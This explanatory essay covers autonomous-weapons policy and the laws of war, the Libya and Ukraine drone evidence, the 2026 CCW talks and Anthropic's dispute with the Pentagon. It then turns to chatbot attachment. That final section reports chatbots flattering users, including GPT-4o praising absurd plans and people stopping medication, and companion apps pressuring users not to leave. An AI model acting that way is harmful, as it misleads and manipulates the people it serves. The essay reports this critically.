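Officials often say a person is "in the loop" if a weapon can't attack without their approval, and "on the loop" if it can attack by itself but they can stop it. American policy requires neither. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses that the earlier version of the Defense Department's directive didn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. The 2023 version calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, American diplomats have said that the phrase is deliberately vague because the right level varies with the circumstances.

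The Pentagon publicly promises more than this. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes an official who said in June 2026 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The same report describes revised targeting guidance from April under which AI would start actions while people monitor them. In June the White House also told the Pentagon to review and update the 2023 directive within 90 days.

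The GGE on LAWS gave a more practical account of control. In its draft, the group asks states to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, to ensure that people can switch the weapon off in time, and to prevent it from significantly changing its own mission, for instance by learning during use. A navy could meet most of these conditions with a gun that guards a closed harbour for six hours, shoots only at fast boats and stops after ten shots. The navy would have real control over that gun without approving each shot.

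People disagree about whether such limits are enough. *Operationalising human control*, an article on the military education website Grounded Curiosity, argues that decisions made beforehand can't replace control during use, and that armies may have to run these weapons at human speed. This can't be a rule for every weapon, because a missile defence that waited for a human would often fire too late. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye denied that the experts' references to control require constant direct control.

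Supporters of a ban usually want to prohibit only some of the weapons that fit the definitions. The ICRC (2026) asks states to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the others to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars. It also wants to ban weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots has similar aims. Missile defences could stay. The arguments for a ban are therefore best judged as arguments for this narrower proposal.

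### Can a machine tell civilians from fighters?

The argument from the laws of war runs as follows:

1. Armies may attack fighters, but not civilians, unless and for as long as those civilians take a direct part in the fighting. They may not attack fighters who are surrendering or are too badly hurt to defend themselves.
2. To tell who is protected, somebody has to judge intentions and circumstances.
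3. A weapon that compares sensor readings with a profile can't make that judgement reliably.
4. So an army that uses such weapons against people is likely to attack some whom the law protects.

The ICRC supports the second premise with the case of a civilian who steals guns from an army base. He remains protected if he plans to sell them for personal gain, but he is a lawful target during the theft if he is taking them to help the enemy. His movements could be identical in both cases. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may also look, to a sensor, much like one about to raise it. Even people disagree about what some signals mean. Some states take a white flag to mean surrender, while others take it to mean only a wish to talk.

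Critics of the argument can grant all this and reject the third premise as a claim about today's sensors. Recognition software keeps improving, and soldiers make mistakes as well. But a high accuracy can be misleading when fighters are rare. Suppose a recogniser is right 99 per cent of the time about fighters and 99 per cent of the time about civilians. It scans 10,000 people, of whom 50 are fighters. (All these numbers are invented.)

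| | Flagged as fighters | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 fighters | 49.5 | 0.5 |
| 9,950 civilians | 99.5 | 9,850.5 |

The system flags about 50 fighters and 100 civilians, so two flags in three are wrong. It misjudges only one civilian in a hundred, but there are 199 civilians for every fighter. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people were fighters, the system would flag 990 fighters and 90 civilians, and only one flag in twelve would be wrong. With 50 fighters, bringing wrong flags down to one in a hundred would require the system to misjudge no more than about one civilian in 20,000.

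The people flagged in this example haven't yet been attacked, and a second check could catch most of the errors. If a second recogniser were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, only about one civilian and 49 fighters would be flagged by both. In practice, the same things tend to fool both systems, such as a farmer carrying a long metal pipe. The example also assumes that the enemy doesn't try to deceive the system and that everyone's status is fixed, whereas a fighter becomes protected the moment he is too badly wounded to defend himself. Nor does it compare the system with soldiers, who would produce the same proportion of false alarms if they were equally accurate and looked at the same crowd.

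The second premise hardly applies to a missile, because a missile can't surrender and won't turn into a civilian object on its way to the ship. The argument therefore supports the proposed ban on weapons that target people, but gives little reason to ban missile defence. The argument also applies to Lavender and to any other system that searches a whole population for a few fighters. An officer reviewing the flags in the example would have to reject two out of three, which is hard for someone who has been told that the system is 99 per cent accurate.

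### Who is responsible?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument about responsibility in 2007. He started from the principle that people can fight a war justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, then asked who that would be when an autonomous weapon kills people unlawfully. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes, and they didn't control it once it was selecting targets on its own. The commander ordered its use but couldn't predict or control whom it would attack. The machine can't be responsible, because it makes no sense to punish it. If nobody can be held responsible, then by Sparrow's principle it is wrong to use the weapon.

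The obvious reply is that the commander is responsible for switching the weapon on. The ICRC holds that commanders must judge whether every possible strike would be lawful before they activate the weapon. A commander who could foresee what it might do is responsible for what it did, and one who couldn't is responsible for using it anyway, which is like firing blind. On this view, Sparrow is wrong to excuse the commander because the weapon was unpredictable, since her fault was using an unpredictable weapon.

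This closes much of the gap, provided that courts and armies accept the ICRC's reading of the law. The remaining cases are those where the commander took every reasonable precaution and the weapon failed in a way nobody could have expected. Ordinary weapons fail like that too. If a bomb's fin breaks and the bomb hits a school, people usually call it an accident rather than a reason to ban bombs. But autonomy could make such cases more common, or help careless commanders pass off negligence as an accident.

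The GGE on LAWS says in its draft that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". That rules out blaming the weapon, but it doesn't help an investigator find the right human. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomes the sentence and adds that responsibility means something only if people have meaningful control. So Sparrow's argument is strongest against weapons that people can't control, and weaker against the harbour gun, which is limited to six hours and ten shots.

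### Dignity

The argument from dignity is about how people are killed, so sensors that identify targets more accurately would not answer it. Its premise is that anyone who kills a human being should at least understand that the target has a life to lose. A machine matches sensor readings to a profile and strikes without that understanding. On this view, people are wronged when a weapon selects them as targets, even if the law would have allowed a soldier to kill them. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* lists the loss of dignity among humanitarian agencies' main objections, along with the loss of human agency and a weaker sense of moral responsibility.

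If dignity requires that whoever kills a person first consider that person, then artillery fire can violate it as well. A gunner who shells a map reference doesn't consider each person standing there, and people in war have long killed this way.

Its defenders can answer that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, sorts people, treating a man as an instance of a pattern such as "adult, moving fast, carrying something long". This version of the argument distinguishes the two, but it is also an objection to any system that puts people on a target list by pattern, even if an officer signs the list, so someone who accepts it should worry about Lavender as much as about an armed drone.

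Another objection to the dignity argument is that if a machine would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, banning it means more civilians die so that a human can make the decision. Some people accept that, just as they would refuse to torture a prisoner even to save lives, while others find it absurd. Evidence can't settle that disagreement, so the argument will probably convince only people who already think the manner of a killing matters a great deal. Its legal standing is also weak. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the experts cut the reference to ethical considerations from their final report.

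### Cheap weapons and faster wars

A hundred remotely controlled drones need about a hundred pilots, while the same number of autonomous drones may need only one officer. Once the software is written, copying it costs almost nothing. Opponents conclude that autonomous weapons will spread to people who could never have trained an air force. Anews reports that the UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons that target people could reach armed groups and criminal organisations.

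The same opponents also worry that speed gives each side a reason to remove the person who approves attacks, since an army whose weapons wait for approval may lose to one whose weapons don't. According to NDTV, the American targeting guidance likewise predicts that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". If both sides did this, a mistake by one machine could provoke the other side's machines before anybody understood what had happened. No third party could halt both sides, as an exchange can halt trading when programs set each other off. The ICRC counts unforeseen interactions with the enemy's systems among the dangers of autonomous weapons.

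Each step can be disputed. Cheap drones under human control have already spread widely, so it's uncertain how much difference autonomy would make. A treaty wouldn't bind criminals, and a state that keeps to a ban may face one that cheats. If speed decides wars, cheating is a serious problem, because the speed that makes these weapons dangerous also gives governments a strong motive to refuse the ban or break it.

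Speed matters most, however, against a missile that will arrive in seconds, and the proposed ban would still allow a machine to shoot that down. It's harder to see why an army would lose a war because a person took half a minute to approve an attack on a group of men. A ban could stop law-abiding companies from making finished weapons that criminals then steal or buy, but it could do much less about somebody who adds recognition software to a shop-bought drone. The risk that these weapons will spread is therefore a reason to act early, but it doesn't show that a treaty would work.

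### Ronald Arkin's case for the machines

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues, by contrast, that autonomous weapons could save civilians if they broke the laws of war less often than human soldiers do, even if they weren't perfect. Soldiers kill people unlawfully because they are frightened, angry, exhausted or out for revenge, and a machine has none of these feelings. It also has no life to protect, so it could hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot first, and it could combine information from several sensors faster than a soldier could.

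Part of the advantage doesn't require autonomy. A pilot who controls a drone from another continent has no reason to fear for his life either, and he can still choose the target. Arkin's point about self-protection therefore mainly supports removing soldiers from danger, not from the decision. Removing human feelings also has a drawback, since a soldier told to shoot prisoners may refuse out of pity or disgust. A machine would refuse only if someone had programmed it to recognise the order as unlawful and no one had removed that program.

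Still, Arkin's case shows what is wrong with comparing machines to an ideal soldier. A fair test would put machines and ordinary soldiers in the same situations, with an enemy who tries to fool both. Peacetime trials would probably overstate how well the machines perform, because hacking, decoys and other countermeasures make these weapons less reliable in war, according to the ICRC. If the machines still did better, opponents who rely only on the argument about civilians would have to change their minds. Until then, Arkin's case is a better reason to keep a future ban open to revision than to use the weapons now.

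### Is existing law enough?

Some governments think no new treaty is needed because the laws of war already apply to every weapon, even though they don't mention AI. Those laws forbid attacks on civilians, attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm relative to the military gain, and weapons that an army can't aim at a military target. Türkiye told the expert group that its work shouldn't lead to a binding treaty, according to the United Nations transcript. National rules can add detail. The US Department of Defense, for example, requires a legal review and realistic tests against opponents who adapt. Its weapons must also stop an attack or request an operator's input if they can't finish within the intended time and area.

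The ICRC also thinks existing law already forbids some autonomous weapons. But in a submission to the UN Secretary-General, it said that states disagree about which limits follow from that law, and that without new rules, practices in the field may gradually weaken that law.

The expert group's final report supports the ICRC on the first point. All the governments accepted that the laws of war apply and that complying with them requires human control and judgement. Yet Human Rights Watch reports that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, after states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes. The ICRC thinks that a weapon whose user can't predict or explain its behaviour is already illegal. The removal of those words is some evidence that not every government agrees, though a government might also object to engineers'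 terms in a legal text.

National rules are also easier to change than a treaty. The American directive allows a senior official to waive its special review in cases of urgent military need, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive itself. The ICRC wants a treaty because it would be harder to abandon, which is probably also why some of the governments that build these weapons don't want one.

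## Autonomous weapons in use, and the attempts to regulate them

For decades, land mines and ships' missile defences have attacked without anyone approving the strike. People disagree about whether an army has sent out a weapon to look for soldiers or vehicles and let it attack whatever it found. Companies, governments and journalists have all claimed that this has happened, but few of them could have checked.

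### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim goes back to a panel of experts that investigated breaches of the UN arms embargo on Libya. In its March 2021 report, the panel described how Libya's government had pushed back Khalifa Haftar's forces a year earlier with Turkish help. The Turkish equipment included the Kargu-2, a four-rotor loitering munition that a soldier can carry.

Two sentences caused the stir. In the first, the panel wrote that retreating fighters and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, without specifying which did what. In the second, it wrote that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

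The second sentence describes what the weapons could do. Many ordinary guided missiles also need no link after launch, because the gunner picks a tank and the missile follows it. Only the word "find" implies that the weapon could choose its own target. The panel gave no date, place or victim for an attack in which a Kargu-2 had done so, and it didn't report that the weapon had killed anybody.

In May 2021 *New Scientist* wrote that drones "may have attacked humans fully autonomously for the first time". The American broadcaster NPR soon ran a headline without the "may", about a military drone "with a mind of its own", and attributed the news to the UN. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, was more careful in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He asked whether somebody had used a flying killer robot in Libya and answered "quite possibly".

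The head of the manufacturer, STM, then told *Nikkei Asia* that the drone can't attack unless an operator presses a button. STM had previously advertised an autonomous mode, so either the advertising or the denial was misleading, and the company had a commercial reason for both. There is good evidence that the drone was in Libya, but only weak evidence that it ever selected a human target autonomously.

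### What drones do by themselves in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced far more evidence, most of it about a more modest kind of autonomy. A small attack drone normally sends video to its pilot by radio, and the pilot steers it into the target. Jammers near the target break that link, often in the last few hundred metres. Engineers have responded with software for three tasks:

- **Navigation:** the drone compares the ground below with stored images and so finds its way without satellite signals.
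- **Homing:** the pilot marks a truck on the screen. In each new video frame, the software looks for the patch that most resembles the marked one, and it steers to keep that patch in the centre.
- **Target search:** the software looks for anything that resembles a truck, chooses one and attacks it.

Only a drone that does the third without asking anyone is an autonomous weapon under the definitions that governments use.

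Manufacturers have made the boldest claims. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone had attacked Russian forces without human oversight, though only on a small scale. Saker, which sells the drone, was claiming that its software had searched for targets itself. In July 2025 Auterion, an American-German firm, announced that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits for homing. An order of that size makes it likely that homing works well enough to be worth buying, but it doesn't show how often soldiers let software choose the target.

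After Ukraine raided Russian air bases in June 2025, its security service said that some drones had lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route. People had chosen the targets, so the AI was used for navigation and perhaps homing. The same month, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. Its evidence included a small computer from captured drones that is powerful enough to run recognition software, which shows that target search was possible. But Ukrainian intelligence works for one side of the war and wants other countries to stop selling Russia such parts.

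The most useful outside study is by Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS, who reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Her figures rely heavily on what people in the Ukrainian war effort told her rather than on a controlled test. She did not find that fully autonomous weapons had replaced people. Reporters who visited Ukrainian units later that year gave similar accounts. The *Wall Street Journal* described groups of drones that, once a person had approved an attack, coordinated when each would strike. The *New York Times* described a drone that finished its attack alone after the pilot had locked it on to a target.

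Statements from 2026 are stronger but less specific. The Red Cross committee's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* says that autonomous weapons are "already a reality", which is certainly true by the committee's own definition, since it includes mines. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* mentions alarm over their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East but describes no specific attack.

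Public evidence from Ukraine indicates that drones widely use autonomous homing and navigation, but it shows few if any cases of drones searching for targets themselves. Someone there has probably let a drone choose its own target, but this is an inference from the fact that both sides have the hardware, the software and a strong motive.

### Why outsiders can seldom tell

The wreckage and video from a drone strike may not show whether a person or the drone chose the target. Suppose two drones of the same model each destroy a truck. The first drone's pilot marked the truck and then lost the link. An officer set the second drone to search a square kilometre and attack any truck in it. Both strikes leave the same crater and burnt circuit board, and the videos may look the same too, because homing software and search software both draw a box around the target.

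The difference lies in the mission settings and the record of the pilot's commands. The drone's copy usually burns with the drone, and the army keeps any other copy. Investigators of the 2010 flash crash could work from an exchange's log of every trade, but no neutral body keeps such a log of a war. The people who know what happened also have little reason to be frank, because companies want to sound advanced to buyers and armies want to appear careful. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) makes a milder version of this point, that public information often doesn't establish how far people were involved in individual attacks.

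Outsiders have sometimes learned the details, usually because a government published them. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait's border with Iraq, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the system had mistaken the plane for a missile and that the crew, with very little time to act, had fired believing they were defending themselves. By the usual definitions this was not an autonomous attack, because people decided to fire. Without the inquiry, it could easily have been described either as an autonomous attack or as a human decision.

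A treaty would face the same difficulty. Inspectors can count missiles, but a ban on letting software choose human targets would depend on settings that a soldier can change in seconds. The treaty could require armies to keep records of each attack, which would help investigators when governments shared them.

### The campaign and its letters, 2013 to 2015

Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013, before most of these drones existed. They wanted a ban in advance, like the one governments agreed on blinding laser weapons in 1995. That October, more than 270 computer scientists, engineers and other experts signed a call for a ban, mainly because they doubted that machines could meet the legal requirements for using force.

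A letter released in July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires made the cause famous. The Future of Life Institute, co-founded by Max Tegmark, organised it, and Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk were among those who signed it. The signatories asked for a ban on *offensive* autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They gave the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet preset criteria, and they expressly excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones.

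The signatories argued mainly that autonomous weapons would spread because they are cheap and, unlike nuclear weapons, don't need rare materials. They also predicted that such weapons would be feasible within years rather than decades. They were right about cheap attack drones and recognition software. They most feared the mass killing of civilians by machines that choose their own targets. That doesn't appear in the record from Ukraine, where cheap drones under human control already kill large numbers of people.

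### The slow talks in Geneva

Governments took up autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which lets countries add protocols on particular weapons. They met informally from 2014 and set up an expert group in 2016. In 2019 the group's members agreed on eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons.

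In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC called for a treaty by 2026. A month later the CCW's members told the expert group to "consider and formulate" the elements of an instrument by consensus, and left open whether it would be binding, according to the United Nations (2025). The group would report in 2026, the year the treaty was supposed to be ready. The campaign Stop Killer Robots objected at once in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*. It was right about the timetable, as the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, conceded that the 2026 deadline would realistically be missed, according to ThePrint.

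Procedural disputes also took up time. Russia accepted the rules for the November 2024 annual meeting only on condition that observers had a smaller role, so the whole meeting took place informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

Supporters did much better in New York, where the UN General Assembly votes by majority. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A second passed a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee, in which every UN member has a seat, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus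 and North Korea. The United States had voted for the first two resolutions. All of the resolutions are recommendations, which no country has to follow.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday 5 September, when the Dutch foreign minister announced it.

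The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, includes in den Bosch's summary of the agreed elements a week later. The elements accept the laws of war and the need for human control. They also describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, explain how people exercise control, list ways to reduce risks over a weapon's lifetime, and deal with responsibility. Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise this control "directly or indirectly", which could include a commander who sets limits beforehand and never sees the target.

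During the final session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, but they weakened it. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. France listed what was still missing, including legal reviews of modified weapons, details of testing, and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission. The last omission matters because the December 2025 draft had asked states to prevent systems from making such changes. A gun assigned to guard a harbour for six hours is under control only if its software can't extend that time.

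According to the United Nations transcript of the group's closing session, Türkiye also stated for the record that the elements create no new legal obligations. The consensus therefore covers a description of the problem and a list of good practices. The decision on whether anyone will have to follow those practices was deferred to November.

### A night of weaker and weaker verbs

*Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama came to the Review Conference wanting 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

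The conference opened on Monday 16 November and should have ended that Friday. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Delegates spent the last two days bargaining over one paragraph. The stages in the table come from *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

| When | What the text proposed |
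|---|---|
| Early in the week | negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | a protocol; then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol"; then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
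| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold favours a treaty, and in his headline he blames Russia and the United States equally, but by his own account it was Russia that refused the last two phrases, reportedly because its delegates had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. The meeting was closed, so he relied on delegates for the details. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed that some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

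The resulting mandate gives the expert group two years, until 2028, to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons by consensus. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. The text could therefore end up as voluntary guidelines rather than a treaty.

Thöni told reporters that the work would clarify which weapons can be prohibited and which can be regulated. Delegates had removed that subject from the wording a few hours earlier, so the two-year talks may begin with a dispute about their purpose. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law gave Reuters what seems a fair assessment: "disappointing but could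 have been much worse".

### Who wants what

Under the consensus rule, a text passes only if none of the CCW's 128 member states objects. Votes of 163 to 5 are not enough there, because any one of the five that belongs to the convention can block the text alone. The rule also lets a government that dislikes a draft wait, since it loses little by refusing and the majority would rather have something than nothing. The majority then makes concession after concession, as it did that Friday night. The CCW last adopted a new protocol in 2003.

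Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law is enough and that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions. It accepts that people should control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. It also claims, without offering evidence, that autonomous weapons can make it easier to respect the laws of war. Ronald Arkin makes a similar case for them.

The United States was more accommodating in tone. Its delegate praised the agreed elements and asked for several more years of work on how existing law applies, with expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The delegate did not ask for new prohibitions. Løvold writes that the United States and Russia both prefer voluntary guidelines. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to Reuters. China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept, and India wanted more deliberation and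 no "stigmatization" of new technology.

The number of supporters depends on what states are asked to support. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. By the middle of the conference, it counted 98 in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The 163 votes in New York were for negotiations on "an instrument", without specifying a binding one, so they can't all be counted as support for a binding treaty.

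The ICRC and the UN leadership wanted the strongest rules. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* covers an August appeal in which Guterres and the ICRC's president warned that the risks had intensified since 2023. Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* reports that Guterres again asked for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" when the conference opened. The ICRC had already called the experts' draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for such a treaty.

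Some supporters of a treaty now want to move the talks out of the CCW. Governments frustrated by the need for consensus have done this before, negotiating the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster bombs in separate conferences. Neither the United States nor Russia joined either ban. South Africa wants a treaty, but it warned in September against moving the talks because the CCW is where the military powers sit. The disagreement is over whether a treaty without those powers is worth having. The mine ban suggests that such a treaty can be useful, since many countries destroyed their stocks, but several European states have recently withdrawn from it because they fear Russia. A ban without the main producers is likely to be weakest where the risk of war is greatest.

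### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government also had a dispute with an AI supplier over limits the supplier had set on the use of its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, had a contract with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. Its terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use", and in late February he gave Anthropic a deadline to agree.

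Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February, saying that today's most advanced models are "not reliable enough" to control fully autonomous weapons. He called partly autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, vital to defending democracies, and allowed that fully autonomous ones might prove necessary one day. Because he objected to the models' reliability and not to autonomous weapons on principle, better models or convincing tests could resolve his objection.

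Pentagon officials replied that they had no intention of using Claude in this way, but that a company shouldn't decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. They had a reasonable point about who should make such decisions in a democracy. But a limit to lawful operations rules out very little here, because American policy allows fully autonomous weapons. In its April 2026 targeting guidance, the Pentagon foresaw a possible need for them, which makes the February assurance less comforting.

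On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement preserved human responsibility for the use of force, which is a weaker condition than requiring a human to approve each attack.

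Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law. Both rulings were provisional and concerned how the government may treat a supplier, so neither court had to decide whether a language model can be trusted with a weapon.

The dispute also didn't show that Claude was choosing targets for drones. The software that homes in on a truck in Ukraine is a small image-recognition program that runs on the drone and has little in common with a large language model. A language model would more plausibly plan missions or assign targets to many drones at once. Anthropic's refusal could keep Claude out of that work, but the department could still buy another model.

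## Emotional attachment to chatbots

Many people talk to chatbots, so researchers can test the fear about seductive assistants on members of the public. A companion chatbot is one designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 adults before they took part in a trial in Britain. A third had turned to AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. Most of them used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and few used an app built for companionship.

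Other surveys give figures from 3 to 75 per cent, largely because they ask different questions. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 2.7 per cent of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England used chatbots for mental health support, and that nearly all of those also had help elsewhere. In the United States, nearly one young person in five asks chatbots for mental health advice, according to *Teens are Relying on AI for Emotional Support. Policymakers Must Respond* (Figueroa, 2026). A survey cited in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that about three quarters of American teenagers have used an AI companion, but that includes teenagers who tried one out of curiosity.

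### Enjoyment, attachment, reliance and addiction

Suppose a man talks to a chatbot every evening. If he looks forward to it, he enjoys it. If he is sad when the service is down and no other chatbot will do, he is attached to it. If he leans on it so much that it distresses him or displaces other people, he relies on it emotionally. He might, for example, stop phoning his brother because he tells the chatbot everything. If he has tried several times to stop but carries on even though he is losing his job because of it, his behaviour looks like addiction.

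These conditions needn't come together. People are attached to their grandmothers without any harm, and a gambler may keep betting long after he has stopped enjoying it. Psychologists who study attachment usually look for four signs: a person seeks the other's company, protests at separation, turns to the other for comfort, and explores the world more confidently because the other is there. For addiction to an activity, many researchers use six components from the psychologist Mark Griffiths:

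- the activity dominates the person's thoughts (salience);
- it changes the person's mood;
- the person needs more and more of it (tolerance);
- stopping causes distress (withdrawal);
- it interferes with the rest of life (conflict);
- attempts to cut down fail (relapse).

Researchers don't always distinguish between the terms. *Frictionless Love* (2026), a study of 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities, relabels tolerance as "attachment to chatbot". A user could then count as attached just for spending more time with a companion each month.

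### Why people bond with a program

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT built the first famous chatbot, ELIZA, in 1966. It had no model of the world. It searched each sentence for a keyword and put the user's words into a ready-made reply, so somebody who typed that she was unhappy might be asked why she was unhappy. TechRadar's *I looked into how AI chatbots respond to emotions* recounts Weizenbaum's surprise that people soon confided in it even though they knew it was a program. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room while she used it.

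People respond socially to a machine that gives them social cues, even when they know it is a machine. The most important cue may be apparent understanding. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, reports research in which people felt close to a chatbot mainly because they felt understood and validated.

ELIZA produced this impression by accident, whereas companies now train chatbots on what people approve of. In a common method, people see two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score that predicts their choices:

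P(first reply preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

Here d is the first reply's score minus the second's. If the first reply is the one that agrees with people, and they choose it 60 times in 100, all else being equal, then d is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41.

Further training pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring replies, with a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. At the mathematical optimum, this multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(d/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A chatbot that used to agree half the time now agrees 98 per cent of the time. So a mild preference among users can become a nearly constant habit in the product, and nobody at the company has to want a flatterer. (The 60 per cent and the β are invented, and real companies use other signals that can pull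 the other way.)

Kirk and colleagues tested whether memory strengthens people's bond with a chatbot, since one that asks how a job interview went may seem to care. They gave some participants a chatbot with access to their earlier conversations. Participants rated its memory at 84 out of 100, against 33 for the version without access, but found it no more engaging or likeable. It seemed slightly more like a friend, by 3 points out of 100. Warm versions without memory also seemed more personalised than cold ones, so much of the effect that people credit to memory may come from warmth.

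Some companies also make leaving harder. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* reports that users who try to delete a Character.AI account see a message warning that they will lose "the love we shared…and the memories we have together". In a 2025 working paper, the Harvard marketing researcher Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that companion apps responded to more than a third of users' farewells with emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint of some secret the user would miss. In their experiments, such replies kept people talking longer, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. A company that measures success by time spent would still count this as a gain.

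### The GPT-4o update and the model's retirement

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon posted conversations in which the updated model praised absurd business plans and applauded people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's explanation fits the arithmetic above. The company said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it and the company had no specific test for flattery. Users' approval was unlikely to reveal the problem, because the model's fault was that it pleased users too much.

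The flattering version lasted only days, but people grew attached to GPT-4o over many months. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and so many users protested that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It removed the model permanently in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people.

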